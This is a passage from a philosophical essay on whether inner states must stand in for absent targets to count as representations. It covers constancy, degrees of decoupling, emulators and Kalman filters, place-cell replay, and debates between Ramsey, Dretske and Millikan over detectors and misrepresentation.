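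The heart is a harder case than she suggests, since it beats faster during exercise and so keeps the muscles supplied with oxygen. That looks like a constant outcome achieved by different behaviours. She could answer that nerves and hormones make most of the adjustment, so we should look there for a directive representation.

### Constancy while the target is present

Burge's version concerns perception. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he argues that perceptual constancy distinguishes perceiving something from merely registering a stimulus. A perceptual system has constancy if it can represent a thing or property as the same while sensory stimulation varies a lot. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, give the example of walking around a square table. The image in your eye keeps changing shape, but you see one table whose shape doesn't change.

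The height of an object's image in the eye is roughly proportional to s/d, where s is the object's height and d is its distance, so the image alone doesn't determine the object's size. Suppose the visual system also estimates the distance, for instance from how far the two eyes turn inwards. Multiplying the image height by this estimate gives a number proportional to s, which stays the same as a cup moves away. Real visual systems are more complicated, and Burge stresses that perceivers don't do any conscious or unconscious reasoning here. Their visual systems work in a way that favours the more likely causes of a given image.

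The cup is in view the whole time. Burge requires that the state not depend on any particular pattern of stimulation, but he does not require that it ever occur without the cup. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's summary of the book, perceiving an object also involves a suitable causal relation to it.

Constancy also makes error possible. If the visual system estimates that a 10-centimetre cup is two metres away when it is one metre away, it will judge the cup to be 20 centimetres tall. The perceiver then misrepresents the size of a cup that is in plain view. Ward mentions that philosophers often insist on separating states from stimuli because this makes misrepresentation possible. That is a good reason to require constancy, but not to require that representations track absent things.

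Adams and Maher don't think constancy is enough for representation. They argue that a constancy mechanism still only produces a response that reliably goes with something in the environment, as simpler sensory responses do. If those simpler responses are not representations, adding constancy changes too little to make the more complex ones representations. Burge can reply that constancy helps to settle what the response is a response to. As you walk around the table, its image changes while its shape stays the same, which suggests that a constant response is a response to the shape.

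A sceptic can answer that something in the input does stay the same, namely the image height multiplied by the distance that the angle of the eyes indicates. A sceptic can always give an answer of this kind, because any state that a system computes from its current input alone also tracks some property of that input, however complicated. Constancy therefore shows only that a state isn't tied to a simple property of the input. To show that it isn't tied to the current input at all, one has to remove the target.

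### Absence

Orlandi requires this stronger separation, defining representations as "performance-guiding states that can occur in the absence of what they represent". In a 2014 book on vision, Orlandi uses this definition to argue that the visual system produces representations but doesn't use any to produce them.

In *Vision and abstraction*, Mole and Zhao (2016) find two tests in the book. The first requires the target to be distal, meaning roughly that it stays constant while viewing conditions change, which is close to Burge's requirement. The second requires the target to be absent, meaning that it stimulates the senses only partly or not at all.

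They argue that vision meets these tests for using representations. In an experiment that Zhao ran with other colleagues, 56 students looked at 400 arrays of coloured disks, each for one second. For half of the students, the colours came in fixed pairs, so that a red disk always had a blue one immediately to its right. For the other half, the red disk's neighbour could be any other colour. After a rest of about two minutes, each student saw a single disk for a tenth of a second and, three seconds later, pointed to where it had been. Students who had seen the fixed pairs pointed slightly closer to the missing partner's usual place than the others did, although they showed no awareness of the pairs.

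The last blue disk had left the screen minutes earlier, and the pairing had been the same wherever on the screen a pair appeared. So the information that shifted the students' pointing was about something absent and distal. But it's less clear that anything stood in for the blue disk. The training may just have changed how the visual system responds to red disks, and that lasting effect could be like a bruise, which doesn't stand in for the blow that caused it. To show that the students used a stand-in, Mole and Zhao would need evidence that some state guided behaviour in a way that suited a blue disk.

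The word "partly" also makes the absence test easier to pass than it looks. When you look at a house from the street, its back wall sends no light to your eyes, so the house only partly stimulates them. Almost everything we see would then count as absent. Klaassen, in *Nature's Providence*, goes further and argues that seeing is representing because it makes available distant things that would otherwise be "absent". In that sense, a table across the room was absent until somebody looked at it. If the requirement is to exclude anything, "absent" should mean that no signal from the target is reaching the system now.

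### Five grades

Even with this meaning fixed, an inner state can be separable from its stimulus in several ways. Let z be 1 when the target is present and 0 when it is absent. Let x be the current input, and let r be 1 when the inner state is active and 0 when it isn't.

1. False alarm: z = 0 but r = 1, because x resembles the input that the target normally causes. In an example from Adams and Maher, a man looking for scorpions swings his net at a plastic one.
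2. Constancy: z = 1 throughout and x varies widely, but r stays at 1. When z changes to 0, r normally changes too. (Without this last condition, a switch that was stuck on would pass.)
3. Persistence: the target switched r on earlier by way of x. Now x contains no signal from the target, but r is still 1 because of that earlier contact.
4. Activation from within: r changes from 0 to 1 while x contains no signal from the target and nothing that resembles one. Other inner states switch it on, as when hunger makes someone think of a bagel.
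5. Use in reasoning about what is not the case: r = 1 while the system's other states register that z = 0, and r helps the system to work out what would happen if z were 1. Someone in a kitchen with no bagels can still work out whether a bagel would fit in the toaster.

If someone holds a candle under a thermostat in a cold room, it registers warmth and so reaches the first grade. If "can occur in the absence of its target" covers false alarms like this, even a thermostat meets the requirement. Excluding thermostats requires a state that isn't fully determined by current input, so the state must at least persist after the input that caused it is gone.

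But simple mechanisms can produce persistence too. After you look at a bright lamp, cells in your retina may go on signalling a spot of light for several seconds, although these cells never had any constancy. So a later grade doesn't always include the earlier ones. A lingering state is a good candidate for a stand-in only if it also leads to behaviour that suits the missing target, as Haugeland's conditions require.

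Picturing a bagel when a friend says "bagel" is a borderline case of activation from within. The word came from outside, but it isn't a signal from a bagel and doesn't resemble one, and it led to the picture only because you knew what it meant. It seems best to count this as activation from within with some outside help, but someone who cares most about independence from current input could reasonably disagree.

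The fifth grade is the only one in which the system must not treat the target as present. Someone who pictures a bagel and then tries to bite it has made a mistake, even if the picture was perfect. The system has to use r to draw conclusions without letting it trigger the behaviour that would suit a real bagel. This makes the fifth grade the clearest case of a stand-in, but it would be far too demanding as a minimum because it would exclude an ordinary memory of where you parked the car.

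### Decoupled and decouplable

Orlandi and Ward both require only that a state be decouplable, meaning that it could occur without its stimulus, or in Ward's case without a particular behaviour, even if it never does. Ward imagines a brain state that has always made you grasp things in the same way because nothing ever interfered. If you lost a finger, the same state would make you grasp with the others. She thinks this is enough to make it a representation, even if you never lose a finger.

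This seems right, because hiding a target doesn't change what kind of state was already there, as with Degenaar and Myin's sideboard. If you are following a friend through a town and they walk behind a wall, your inner state doesn't become a representation when they disappear and stop being one when they reappear.

But it is harder to find out what a state could do than what it is doing. The obvious test is to hide the target and see whether the state stays active and still guides behaviour properly. If it does, we know the state can work without the target present. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the experimenter may have hidden the target for too long or given the animal no reason to keep track of it.

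The other method is to look at the mechanism. Suppose that the state at time t depends only on the input at that time:

r(t) = f(x(t))

Then no experiment will ever reveal persistence or activation from within, because earlier contact with the target and other inner states make no difference to r. The system can still produce false alarms, and it can have constancy if f is complicated enough. Now suppose instead that

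r(t) = f(x(t), r(t − 1), m(t))

where m(t) stands for the system's other inner states. Persistence and activation from within are now possible, though the equation doesn't guarantee them. Whether they occur depends on f. For example, f might give r(t − 1) so little weight that the state always disappears as soon as the target does.

We judge other untested abilities in much the same way. A wine glass that nobody has dropped is fragile, and we know this from its structure and from what happened to similar glasses. With a computer program, an experimenter can get even better evidence by running an exact copy in circumstances that the original never meets.

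In either method, the experimenter has to change the circumstances and leave the system alone. An electrode can switch on a frog's fly detector when there is no fly, but this doesn't show that the frog could switch it on by itself. If experimenters could rebuild the system, everything would be decouplable, since even a thermostat could remember yesterday's temperature if someone added a memory chip. Learning is less clear-cut, because an animal that can't keep track of a hidden object today might be able to learn how in a week. We don't normally say that someone can speak Finnish just because they could learn it, and it makes sense to treat inner states the same way.

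### Four cases

The table below rates what each state can do as the system stands. "Not needed" means the person could probably do it but the case doesn't require it.

The frog here is the simplified one from philosophers' examples, whose fly detector only ever makes it turn its head and snap. Real frogs may do better. The frog's score for constancy depends on what the detector's target is taken to be. The detector responds to small dark moving things in different places, so it shows some constancy if those are the target. It does worse if the target is flies, because it responds the same way to a moving pellet.

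The scores for the bagel and Ward's version of the example both depend on the assumption that imagining a bagel involves the same inner state as recognizing one. If the brain uses separate states for imagining and recognizing, people's ability to imagine bagels doesn't show that the state they use to recognize a bagel can occur when no bagel is present.

| Case | False alarm | Constancy | Persistence | Activation from within | Reasoning about what is not the case |
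|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, with a candle under it | No | No, apart from a short lag | No | No |
| Frog's fly detector | Yes, with a moving pellet | A little | No | No | No |
| Following a friend who walks behind a wall | Yes, with a stranger in the same coat | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |
| Imagining a bagel | Yes, with a plastic bagel | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Only if the person uses the image to work something out |

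## How can a system keep a stand-in for something it no longer senses?

A stand-in often has to change while its target is out of reach. If a friend walks behind a wall, a state that stays fixed on the spot where they disappeared will be wrong within a second or two. In "Towards a Cognitive Robotics" (1999), Clark and Grush suggested how brains might deal with this, starting from the control of ordinary arm movements rather than from memory or imagination.

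### Predicting where your hand is

When you reach for a cup, sensors in your muscles and joints send signals about the position of your arm. In *Computational Thinkers*, a set of lecture slides based on the 1999 paper, Clark says it takes at least 200 to 500 milliseconds before the brain can use these signals. But people seem to correct a reach within its first 70 milliseconds. Chemical engineers have a similar problem. If they wait until a sensor shows that a reaction is going wrong, it may be too late to add the chemical that would have fixed it.

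One solution is an emulator, an inner model that predicts how something will change. For the arm, the proposal works like this:

1. The brain's motor centres send a command to the muscles.
2. A copy of the command goes to the emulator, which already holds an estimate of the arm's position and movement.
3. The emulator computes what the arm will do and what signals the sensors should send as a result.
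4. The motor centres use these predicted signals to adjust the movement straight away.
5. When the real signals arrive, any mismatch with the prediction corrects the emulator's estimate.

Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, developed this into a general theory of movement, imagery and perception. He points out that an emulator could be a large table of past commands and their results, or it could have separate parts for quantities such as elbow angle and muscle tension, with the parts affecting each other as the real quantities do. Grush assumes that the brain's emulators are closer to the second kind, though he says that only experiments can settle it. If he is right, each quantity has a definite vehicle, such as a group of neurons that fires faster as the elbow angle increases. Either kind of emulator has to keep learning, because limbs grow and muscles get weaker.

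### Prediction and correction

Grush borrows the mathematics from the Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track things with imperfect sensors. In its simplest form,

new estimate = prediction + K(measurement − prediction)

K, called the gain, is a number between 0 and 1. The measurement replaces the prediction completely if K is 1 and has no effect if K is 0.

Suppose an object moves 1 metre per step, and the filter's last estimate of its position was 2.0 metres. The filter predicts 3.0 metres for the next step. A sensor then measures 3.4 metres. With K = 0.5, the new estimate is 3.0 + 0.5 × (3.4 − 3.0) = 3.2 metres.

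Now the object goes behind a screen, so there are no more measurements. The filter keeps adding 1 metre per step, and the estimate rises to 4.2 and then 5.2. If the object stopped at 4.5, the estimate is now wrong by 0.7 metres. Nothing in the current input caused this error, unlike a thermostat's error when someone holds a candle under it. The estimate depends only on earlier measurements and the rule that the object moves 1 metre per step.

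The gain depends on how reliable the prediction and the sensor are. For a single quantity, K = P/(P + R), where P is the expected squared error of the prediction and R is that of the measurement. If both are 0.04, K is 0.5, and the correction reduces the expected squared error to (1 − K)P = 0.02. If unpredictable changes in the object's movement add 0.02 to this error at every step, P returns to 0.04 each time while the object is visible, and K stays at 0.5. While the object is hidden, P keeps growing, so the next measurement gets more weight the longer the object stays hidden. After two steps behind the screen, P is 0.08 when the object reappears, and K is 0.08/0.12, or about 0.67.

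If the object reappears at 4.5 metres, where it stopped, the filter predicts 6.2 and corrects its estimate to about 5.1. The estimate will never fully match the object's position, because the filter keeps adding 1 metre at every step. To fix this, the filter would have to estimate the object's speed as well as its position.

Grush's example is a ship's navigation team, which marks the ship's expected position on a chart and then adjusts the mark using bearings on landmarks or stars. In fog the team can keep marking positions without bearings, but winds and currents will make the marks less accurate over time.

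### Evidence from movement and imagery

Two of the simplest theories of reaching don't fully fit the evidence. One is that the brain fixes all the commands before the arm moves. This fits a finding that Grush mentions in an earlier draft, *An introduction to the main principles of emulation* (2002), that people who can neither see nor feel their arm still get most of the way to a target and mostly go wrong at the end. But it doesn't fit the early corrections. The other theory is that signals from the arm guide the whole movement, but those signals are too slow.

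In a 1995 experiment by Daniel Wolpert and colleagues, people moved a hand they couldn't see and then estimated where it was. They overestimated how far it had gone. The error grew with the duration of the movement up to about one second, then shrank. The pattern was the same whether a force helped the movement, resisted it, or was absent. A Kalman filter explains this well. Early in the movement, the estimate comes almost entirely from prediction, so a small initial error grows. Later, signals from the arm start to correct it. Wolpert's team argued that neither prediction alone nor the senses alone would produce this rise and fall.

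An emulator can also run without any movement. Grush thinks this is how people imagine moving. The gain drops to zero, so the senses no longer correct the estimate, and the brain stops its commands from reaching the muscles. Copies of the commands still drive the emulator, which produces a sequence of predicted sensations. This is the grade of decoupling called activation from within.

Some of the evidence supports Grush. Imagining an action takes about as long as doing it, and people's top speed for moving a finger between two targets is the same in imagination as in reality. Many of the brain areas that control movement are also active when people imagine moving. But these findings also fit a simpler theory, that imagining a movement is just the motor centres being active while disconnected from the muscles. Grush replies that a command to bend the elbow is not the same as the feeling of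 a bending elbow, so something has to turn the command into the feeling. Similarly, a pilot's hand movements change the view in a flight simulator but not in an empty room.

Grush also mentions people who feel a phantom limb after an amputation. Those who can't move the phantom often had a paralysed limb before the amputation. He suggests that their emulators had learned that commands to the limb have no effect. The explanation is ingenious, but the clinical pattern it rests on has exceptions.

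### Is the hand ever absent?

Anthony Chemero, a philosopher who doubts that cognition needs inner representations, defined a target as absent in a 2009 book if it has no local causal effects while the representation is present. *Chemero (2009), Chapter 3* (2011), a blog post about the book, quotes this definition, which helps to show what is wrong with using reaching as an example.

By this definition, your hand is never absent while you reach for a cup, because it is attached to you and sends signals throughout. Gallagher (2015), in *Re-presenting representations*, makes the objection in more detail. The emulator predicts the next signal from the arm, but the last signal has just updated that prediction. Gallagher concludes that such a process can't be detached from the movement it helps to control. He quotes Clark and Grush's admission that basic motor emulation "does indeed fall short"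 of full decoupling.

Part of this objection would also rule out memory as a stand-in. A memory of where you parked depends on earlier contact with the car, and nobody thinks this stops it from standing in for the car's location. But Gallagher is right that the arm keeps sending signals, so reaching is not much like tracking an object behind a screen.

The delay alone is a weak reason to call the hand's current position absent, since all signals take time and everything we see would then be absent too. However, the emulator compensates for the delay, whereas a thermostat just responds to slightly old information. This makes the emulator more interesting than a thermostat, though it still stays close to the current input.

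The philosopher Mark Rowlands replies that a state is decoupled enough if it can be wrong, as when a cricketer's fingers point up for a ball that arrives low. But by that standard, a thermostat is decoupled too. Gallagher adds that people can imagine an action they don't intend to perform without misrepresenting anything.

Clark's reply is more convincing. In *Computational Thinkers* he accepts that a forward model could always run just ahead of action and do nothing else. Anyone who says that such a model's states stand in for the arm would have to explain why they don't merely carry information about it. But Clark thinks that emulators can also run offline. Pezzulo's *Grounding Procedural and Declarative Knowledge in Sensorimotor Anticipation* suggests that a system could do this by feeding each short prediction back in as the starting point for the next, while holding back the motor commands.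 Pezzulo thinks that online predictions are already representations of a practical kind before the system uses them offline.

If the same circuit handles both moving and imagining movement, its states are decouplable even during an ordinary reach. But brain scans show only that similar areas are active in both. Each area contains a huge number of neurons, so the scans don't show that the same states are involved.

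### Anticipation without a model

Other critics think the emulator is unnecessary even for prediction. Stepp and Turvey (2009), in *On strong anticipation*, begin with a baseball player catching a high ball. The player could work out where the ball will land and run there, but could also run so that the ball's image keeps rising at a constant speed. A player who manages this will get to where the ball comes down in time to catch it, without having predicted where that is.

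They then describe a stranger effect, called anticipating synchronization, in which one system runs ahead of another system that is driving it. Physicists have produced it with a pair of lasers. The general form is

dx/dt = f(x)

dy/dt = g(y) + k(x − y(t − τ))

Here x is the driver and y is the follower. The functions f and g describe how each would change on its own, k is the strength of the connection, and τ is a delay. The last term pushes y until y's value τ seconds ago matches x's value now. If they keep matching, y's value now is the value x will have τ seconds from now, even though the equations use only present and past values.

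Suppose the driver is a target moving at 1 metre per second, and τ is 0.2 seconds. A follower that would also move at 1 metre per second on its own settles exactly 20 centimetres ahead of the target. If the follower wouldn't move at all on its own (g = 0), it settles 1 × (τ − 1/k) metres ahead, which is about 3 centimetres when k = 6 per second. So Stepp and Turvey are right that a system can anticipate without any inner process that resembles its target.

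But suppose a screen hides the target, which cuts the connection and makes k zero. The first follower carries on at 1 metre per second, while the second stops immediately. Coupling can explain how a system runs ahead of something present, but to keep up with something hidden, the system needs an inner process that changes roughly as the target does. Stepp and Turvey's own simulations fit this, because how long the follower stays in step after they disconnect it depends on how well its settings match the driver's.

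The first follower also looks much like an emulator. It has its own version of the target's motion, and the term k(x − y(t − τ)) corrects that version by a fraction of the mismatch, much as the Kalman filter does. Stepp and Turvey would say that nothing in it predicts the future or uses a model. But in *Anticipation from sensation*, Eberle, Nasuto and Hayashi built a controller that combines anticipating synchronization with an internal model.

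Some evidence suggests that people behave like the equations. In *Anticipation in feedback-delayed manual tracking of a chaotic oscillator*, Stepp (2009) asked ten students to use a stylus to keep a green square on top of a blue one that moved around a screen in a hard-to-predict way. The computer delayed the green square's movements by between 20 milliseconds and 1 second. With delays of 200 and 400 milliseconds, the students' hands ran ahead of the blue square. From 600 milliseconds on, they no longer led or trailed reliably. Stepp found it striking that they led by less at 200 milliseconds than at 400, although they were clearly capable of the larger lead. The coupled equations predict this, but so would almost any sensible theory, because leading by more than the delay would put the green square in front of the blue one. The blue square was also visible the whole time, so the experiment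 doesn't show what people do when it disappears.

Daily rhythms, like the sunflower's, are a better test. Many organisms keep them up for a while in constant darkness, which Bechtel takes as evidence of an inner clock that represents the time of day. Stepp, Chemero and Turvey (2011) reply in *Philosophy for the Rest of Cognitive Science* that these rhythms often fade, either gradually or abruptly. The rhythms of coupled oscillators also fade this way when the simulated daylight stops, and Stepp and colleagues say that anyone who believes in representations has to explain the fading.

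How a system does this doesn't seem very difficult to explain. An estimate that nothing corrects should get worse, like a navigator's mark of the ship's position in fog. In fruit flies, biologists know much of what keeps the daily cycle going. A gene produces a protein that builds up, shuts off the gene, and then breaks down, which lets the gene start again. Both sides can accept that this process continues in the dark, but they disagree about whether it helps to call it a representation.

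Clark faced the same question about emulators, since they are also dynamical systems. He answered in *Computational Thinkers* that if we know one unit in a network stands for the angle of the elbow, we can understand why its connections to the other units are useful. We can also see what very different circuits would have in common if they did the same job. This is a good reason to talk about representations in an emulator with many parts, but a weaker one for a simple clock, where the equations leave less to explain.

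### Place cells

Chemero also complains that Grush designed emulators to represent parts of the body, which leaves it unclear how a state could come to represent the outside world. The best-studied candidates for stand-ins for outside things are place cells, which John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky discovered in 1971. These neurons are in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and each one fires mostly when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another, and researchers who record enough of them can work out where the rat is.

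Place cells also fire in order when the rat isn't moving along the path, which suggests that they are more than elaborate detectors. In these events, called replay, a firing sequence that normally takes several seconds as the rat runs takes only about a tenth of a second.

Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded place cells in three rats in 1994, while the rats explored and while they slept before and afterwards. Pairs of cells that had fired together during exploration were more likely to fire together in the sleep that followed than in the sleep before. Sleeping rats weren't getting signals from the places they had explored, so this is good evidence of activity without current input from the target. But because the rats were asleep, the activity wasn't guiding behaviour at the time.

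In a 2013 experiment, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster had four rats look for food in an arena 2 metres square with 36 identical wells. The food alternated between a "home" well, which stayed the same all day, and an unpredictable one. The researchers recorded up to 250 cells at once and first measured where each cell fired as the rat moved. Then, for moments when the rat was awake but standing still, they calculated which positions would best explain the firing.

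Before a rat set off for home, its cells often fired in a sequence that traced a path from where it stood to the home well. These sequences predicted the route the rat then took, even when it had never gone home from that starting point on that day's layout, so the cells weren't just repeating an earlier run.

Anoopum Gupta and colleagues found something similar in 2010, in a maze with two loops. Rats that had been running one loop for more than ten minutes still replayed the other. Some replayed sequences joined parts of the maze into paths the rats had never taken. A lasting trace of earlier runs can't fully explain these paths, although the rats did know the separate parts.

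These results leave two problems. The rats could see the room around them, so they still had some sensory contact with the places in the replayed paths. Also, a replayed sequence might predict a route without helping to cause it. In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues tested whether replay has a causal role by using electrical pulses to interrupt the bursts of activity in which it occurs. Awake rats that were learning a W-shaped track then made more mistakes on trips where they had to remember which arm they had just visited, but not on the simpler trips back to the middle. This shows that the bursts matter for some tasks, but the pulses disrupted every burst regardless of which path the cells were tracing, so the experiment doesn't show that a rat turns left because its cells have just traced the path to the left.

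Still, place cells are a better example than reaching. The same cells that fire when a rat is at a location also fire when it is somewhere else, and experimenters can identify individual cells instead of relying on overlapping brain areas. If a representation only has to be decouplable, this is a good reason to think place cells represent a location even while the rat is there.

### Finding out that a state was wrong

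*What does it mean to represent?* (Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, 2022) agrees that a representation must be causally decoupled from its target, for a reason similar to the argument about Watt's governor. In a row of falling dominoes, the first domino affects the third only by knocking over the second, so saying that the second represents the first explains nothing.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya also require that the system be able to discover its own mistakes. If you take a piece of rope for a snake, you assume it has properties you can't see yet, such as being able to bite. When it turns out not to have them, you can drop the idea. A fly-detecting neuron in a frog may fire at a dot on a screen, and an observer who knows how frogs evolved can call this an error. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya don't think this is enough, because the frog's evolutionary history plays no part in what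 happens inside the frog now.

A small simulated neural network illustrates the idea. It has a unit for salt and a unit for sugar. Each can keep itself active through a connection to itself, and each inhibits the other. Units for simpler things, such as "looking", "white", "tasting" and "salty", are in a layer below. The salt unit switches on when "looking" and "white" are both active, or when "tasting" and "salty" are.

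Each of the simpler units has two error units. One becomes active when something expected is missing, and the other when something unexpected is present. Suppose the network has settled on salt after input for white grains. If "tasting" then becomes active but "salty" doesn't, the first kind of error unit switches on for "salty". An unexpected taste would switch on the second kind. Together, the error units inhibit the salt unit, so the network can settle on sugar instead.

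The Kalman filter has a simpler version of this. When the object comes out from behind the screen somewhere other than predicted, the filter itself computes the difference between measurement and prediction and uses it as an error signal. However, the filter can only correct a number, whereas the salt network can replace one hypothesis with another.

The simulation shows that a few simple parts can detect this kind of mistake. It doesn't show that brains work this way, since Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya chose the units and their connections by hand. It is also better evidence about falsifiability than about absence. The self-connections should let the salt unit stay on after its input has gone, but the published runs are of perceived situations, in which there is something to look at or taste. The grains are present in these runs, and only a property of them is missing, such as their taste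 before anyone has tasted them.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya use the same standard to argue that an ordinary feedforward network, in which signals only pass from input to output, has no representations. If such a network classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old, they say, it has correctly detected wrinkles and has made no mistake from its own point of view. But if the network's state is supposed to represent age, that state is wrong whether or not the network can detect the error.

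## Can a state that only detects what is present be a representation?

Calling a state wrong assumes that it has the function of representing something correctly. A network that classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old has made a mistake only if one of its states has the function of representing age. Some philosophers think a detector can't have that kind of function. Others think many detectors do, and that a representation therefore doesn't have to be able to stand in for something absent.

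### The job description challenge

Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, argues that anyone who calls an inner state a representation must describe, in physical or computational terms, what the state does that makes it one. He calls this the job description challenge and illustrates it with a pump. Suppose a biologist claims that some organ contains a pump and, when asked how it pumps, says that it absorbs a chemical. A pump has to move material from one place to another, and calling the part a pump explains nothing if it doesn't do that.

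What makes a state a representation is a different question from where it gets its content. A compass needle is about north because its position depends on the Earth's magnetic field. But someone could fully understand the magnetism without knowing that people use compasses to find their way. The needle serves as a representation because walkers look at it to learn which way they are facing.

No one inside a brain reads its states. If a theorist posits such a reader, the reader's understanding needs explaining too. If the theorist instead counts every state that passes an effect along as a representation, the word comes to mean little more than "inner cause". A good account of what representations do has to avoid both problems.

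Ramsey thinks that theories which treat the mind as roughly like a digital computer can explain how an inner state serves as a representation, because they involve inner models that work much as maps do. He is far less impressed by theories based on neural networks, and by much of neuroscience. He compares their talk of representations to the solid spheres of ancient astronomy, which were supposed to hold the stars in place as they circled the Earth. Astronomers kept the spheres even after Copernicus proposed that the Earth spins and the stars stand still, which meant the spheres were no longer needed.

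### Why a detector looks like a relay

In a later chapter of the same book, *The receptor notion and its problems*, Ramsey attacks the idea that a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it, which would make rust a representation of water and oxygen. He thinks scientists rely on this idea when they say cells in the visual cortex represent edges.

An obvious repair is to add that the state must have the function of indicating its cause. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, uses the firing pin of a gun to show why Ramsey's followers think this isn't enough. Let V be the pin's touching the cartridge and T the trigger's having been pulled. The pin's position indicates what has happened to the trigger, because

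P(T | V) > P(T)

If someone fires a gun once a week, the trigger is very unlikely to be pulled at a randomly chosen moment, but it is almost certain to have been pulled if the firing pin has moved. The pin's movement therefore indicates a trigger pull, and gunsmiths put the pin there because it does. But nobody thinks that a gun contains a representation of its trigger. The pin is a relay that passes a push from one part to the next, and a thermostat's strip is much the same.

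Facchin lists three problems with counting states that only detect what is present as representations. Almost anything that responds reliably to its surroundings would represent them. The concept of representation would no longer pick out anything psychological. And it wouldn't help to explain anything, since we already understand thermostats completely without it.

Relying on a dependence is also different from learning something from it. *Representation and mental representation* (Rupert, 2018) discusses Ramsey's example of someone who plants a tree to shade their garden. They use the shade's dependence on the tree but don't learn anything from it, as they would if they read the time from the tree's shadow. Ramsey thinks detectors in the brain are like the tree that gives shade. Salay, in *Why Neurons Cannot be Detectors*, agrees with him and notes that people in AI also describe the units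 of neural networks as detectors.

### Krakauer and Ramsey

Ramsey has recently returned to the argument with John Krakauer, a neuroscientist who studies movement. Their paper is in a special issue on representation in neuroscience and AI, and the issue's editors, Sprevak and Fallon, summarize it in *Intro to the Symposium*. Krakauer and Ramsey are responding to a 2024 paper by Pohl and colleagues about how neuroscientists show that a neural response represents a feature. Neuroscientists do this by showing that the response is sensitive to the feature, specific to it, unaffected by other features, and used by the rest of the brain. Krakauer and Ramsey reply that calling such a response a causal mediator explains and predicts just as much as calling it a representation. They want a higher standard of evidence, which might depend on how later, higher-level computations use the response.

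When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the plural components from Pythia-70M's activations, the model switched to singular verbs. Two descriptions predict this result. One is that the model lost its representation of the subject as plural. The other is that the word "men" caused a state, which caused "are", and the experimenters broke this causal chain by removing the state.

That is a fair complaint about this kind of experiment, but equal predictions don't show that there is no representation. As with the walk back to a parked car, a complete causal account may not explain why the behaviour fits its target. So Krakauer and Ramsey need to show that, for detectors, the causal account does explain this fit.

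Krakauer would restrict the word "representation" further, to overt, deliberate thought, such as working out over breakfast how to rearrange the furniture in another room. On his view, a cell that responds to edges doesn't represent anything, and neither does the mechanism that guides your hand as you reach for a cup, even if that mechanism is an emulator.

Krakauer has a good reason to restrict the word "representation". Finding cells that respond to edges doesn't explain how anyone thinks about edges, and using one word for both can make it seem as though it does. But in a discussion with Krakauer and others published by The Transmitter (2025), the philosopher Rosa Cao suggested letting neuroscientists keep the word, as long as they don't pretend that their kind of representation explains the mental kind. This seems more practical. When a rat's place cells trace its path home before it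 sets off, this isn't deliberate thought as far as anyone knows, but it looks a lot like consulting a map, and Krakauer's restriction would leave us without a word for it.

### How a detector can be wrong

Many philosophers say that a state can't represent anything unless it could misrepresent. Burge's constancy allows for misrepresentation even while the target is in view. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan thought that even some simple detectors can misrepresent.

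Dretske began with a theory of information. As Rupert explains it, a state v carries the information that i if i is certain whenever v is active, so that P(i | v) = 1. Information in this sense can't be false. If a farmer's "cow" state sometimes comes on for horses, it carries only the information that a cow or a horse is present, which is true every time. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

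Dretske accounted for error by giving the state a function. On this approach, a state can be wrong only if it has the function of carrying information and can perform that function badly. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes this as the most popular approach to error.

The simplified frog has a fly detector that makes it snap at small dark moving things. Suppose that over many generations, its ancestors' detectors came on 900 times for flies and 100 times for drifting seeds. Then P(fly | active) was 0.9, and by the strict definition the state only ever carried the information "fly or seed". But snapping at seeds provided no food. The 900 flies explain why frogs with this detector survived and why it is connected to the tongue today, so its function is to indicate flies. If a researcher now rolls 20 pellets past a frog and it snaps at all of them, the state is wrong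 20 times, though it would be right each time if it meant "fly or seed or pellet". The frog makes these errors about pellets it can see, without having to remember or imagine anything.

Dretske and Millikan would describe the frog differently. Dretske thought a state gets its function from learning during an animal's own life, so by his standard a frog that snaps purely by instinct doesn't represent flies. Millikan thinks natural selection can give a state its function, and that the state's content also depends on the part of the animal that uses it. The snapping mechanism feeds the frog only if there is food where the tongue lands, so the state's content concerns food. Karen Neander, another philosopher who bases content on function, thought such states represent something small, dark and moving. In that case the frog is right about the pellet, and it would be wrong only if, say, a damaged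 cell switched the detector on with nothing there. The three disagree about which cases are errors, but none needs absent things to explain how errors are possible.

Dretske also had an answer to the job description challenge. When a soprano's high note breaks a glass, the meaning of the word she is singing has nothing to do with it, and the content of a brain state might be equally irrelevant to what the state does. Dretske agreed that physical properties trigger each movement, but he thought content could explain why the state has the effects it does. The farmer's "cow" state makes the farmer fetch a milking stool. This connection was strengthened when a cow set off the state, because the stool was useful then, but not when a horse did. So the state makes the farmer fetch a stool rather than a saddle because it correlates with cows.

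Ramsey doesn't think function is enough. He complains that theories like Millikan's rely on the idea of a state functioning properly as a representation without explaining in enough detail what that involves. A function gives us a standard for malfunction, but something more is needed to make a malfunction an error about the world. In a worn gun, the firing pin may slip forward when nobody has touched the trigger. The pin has failed to do its job, but it would be strange to say that it has misrepresented the trigger. A failing heart doesn't misrepresent anything either.

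Even so, anyone who requires stand-ins on the grounds that representations must be able to be wrong has to explain what is missing from the frog. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, for instance, say that the frog can't discover its mistake, which is a demand for more than error. (Jacqueline Harding has proposed that a state in a language model should also have to be capable of misrepresenting.)

### Does it matter what surrounds the detector?

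Rupert, who builds on Dretske, thinks that Ramsey looks too closely at the detector and not enough at the system around it. He argues that a detector becomes a mental representation when it meets three conditions:

1. It is part of a system whose parts together explain intelligent behaviour, such as holding a conversation or finding a way through a building.
2. It helps to guide this behaviour partly because of what it tracks. In particular, it contributes to behaviour towards the very thing that it detects.
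3. It has this role because of processes that are distinctive of cognition. One of Rupert's examples is backpropagation, a procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights to reduce its errors.

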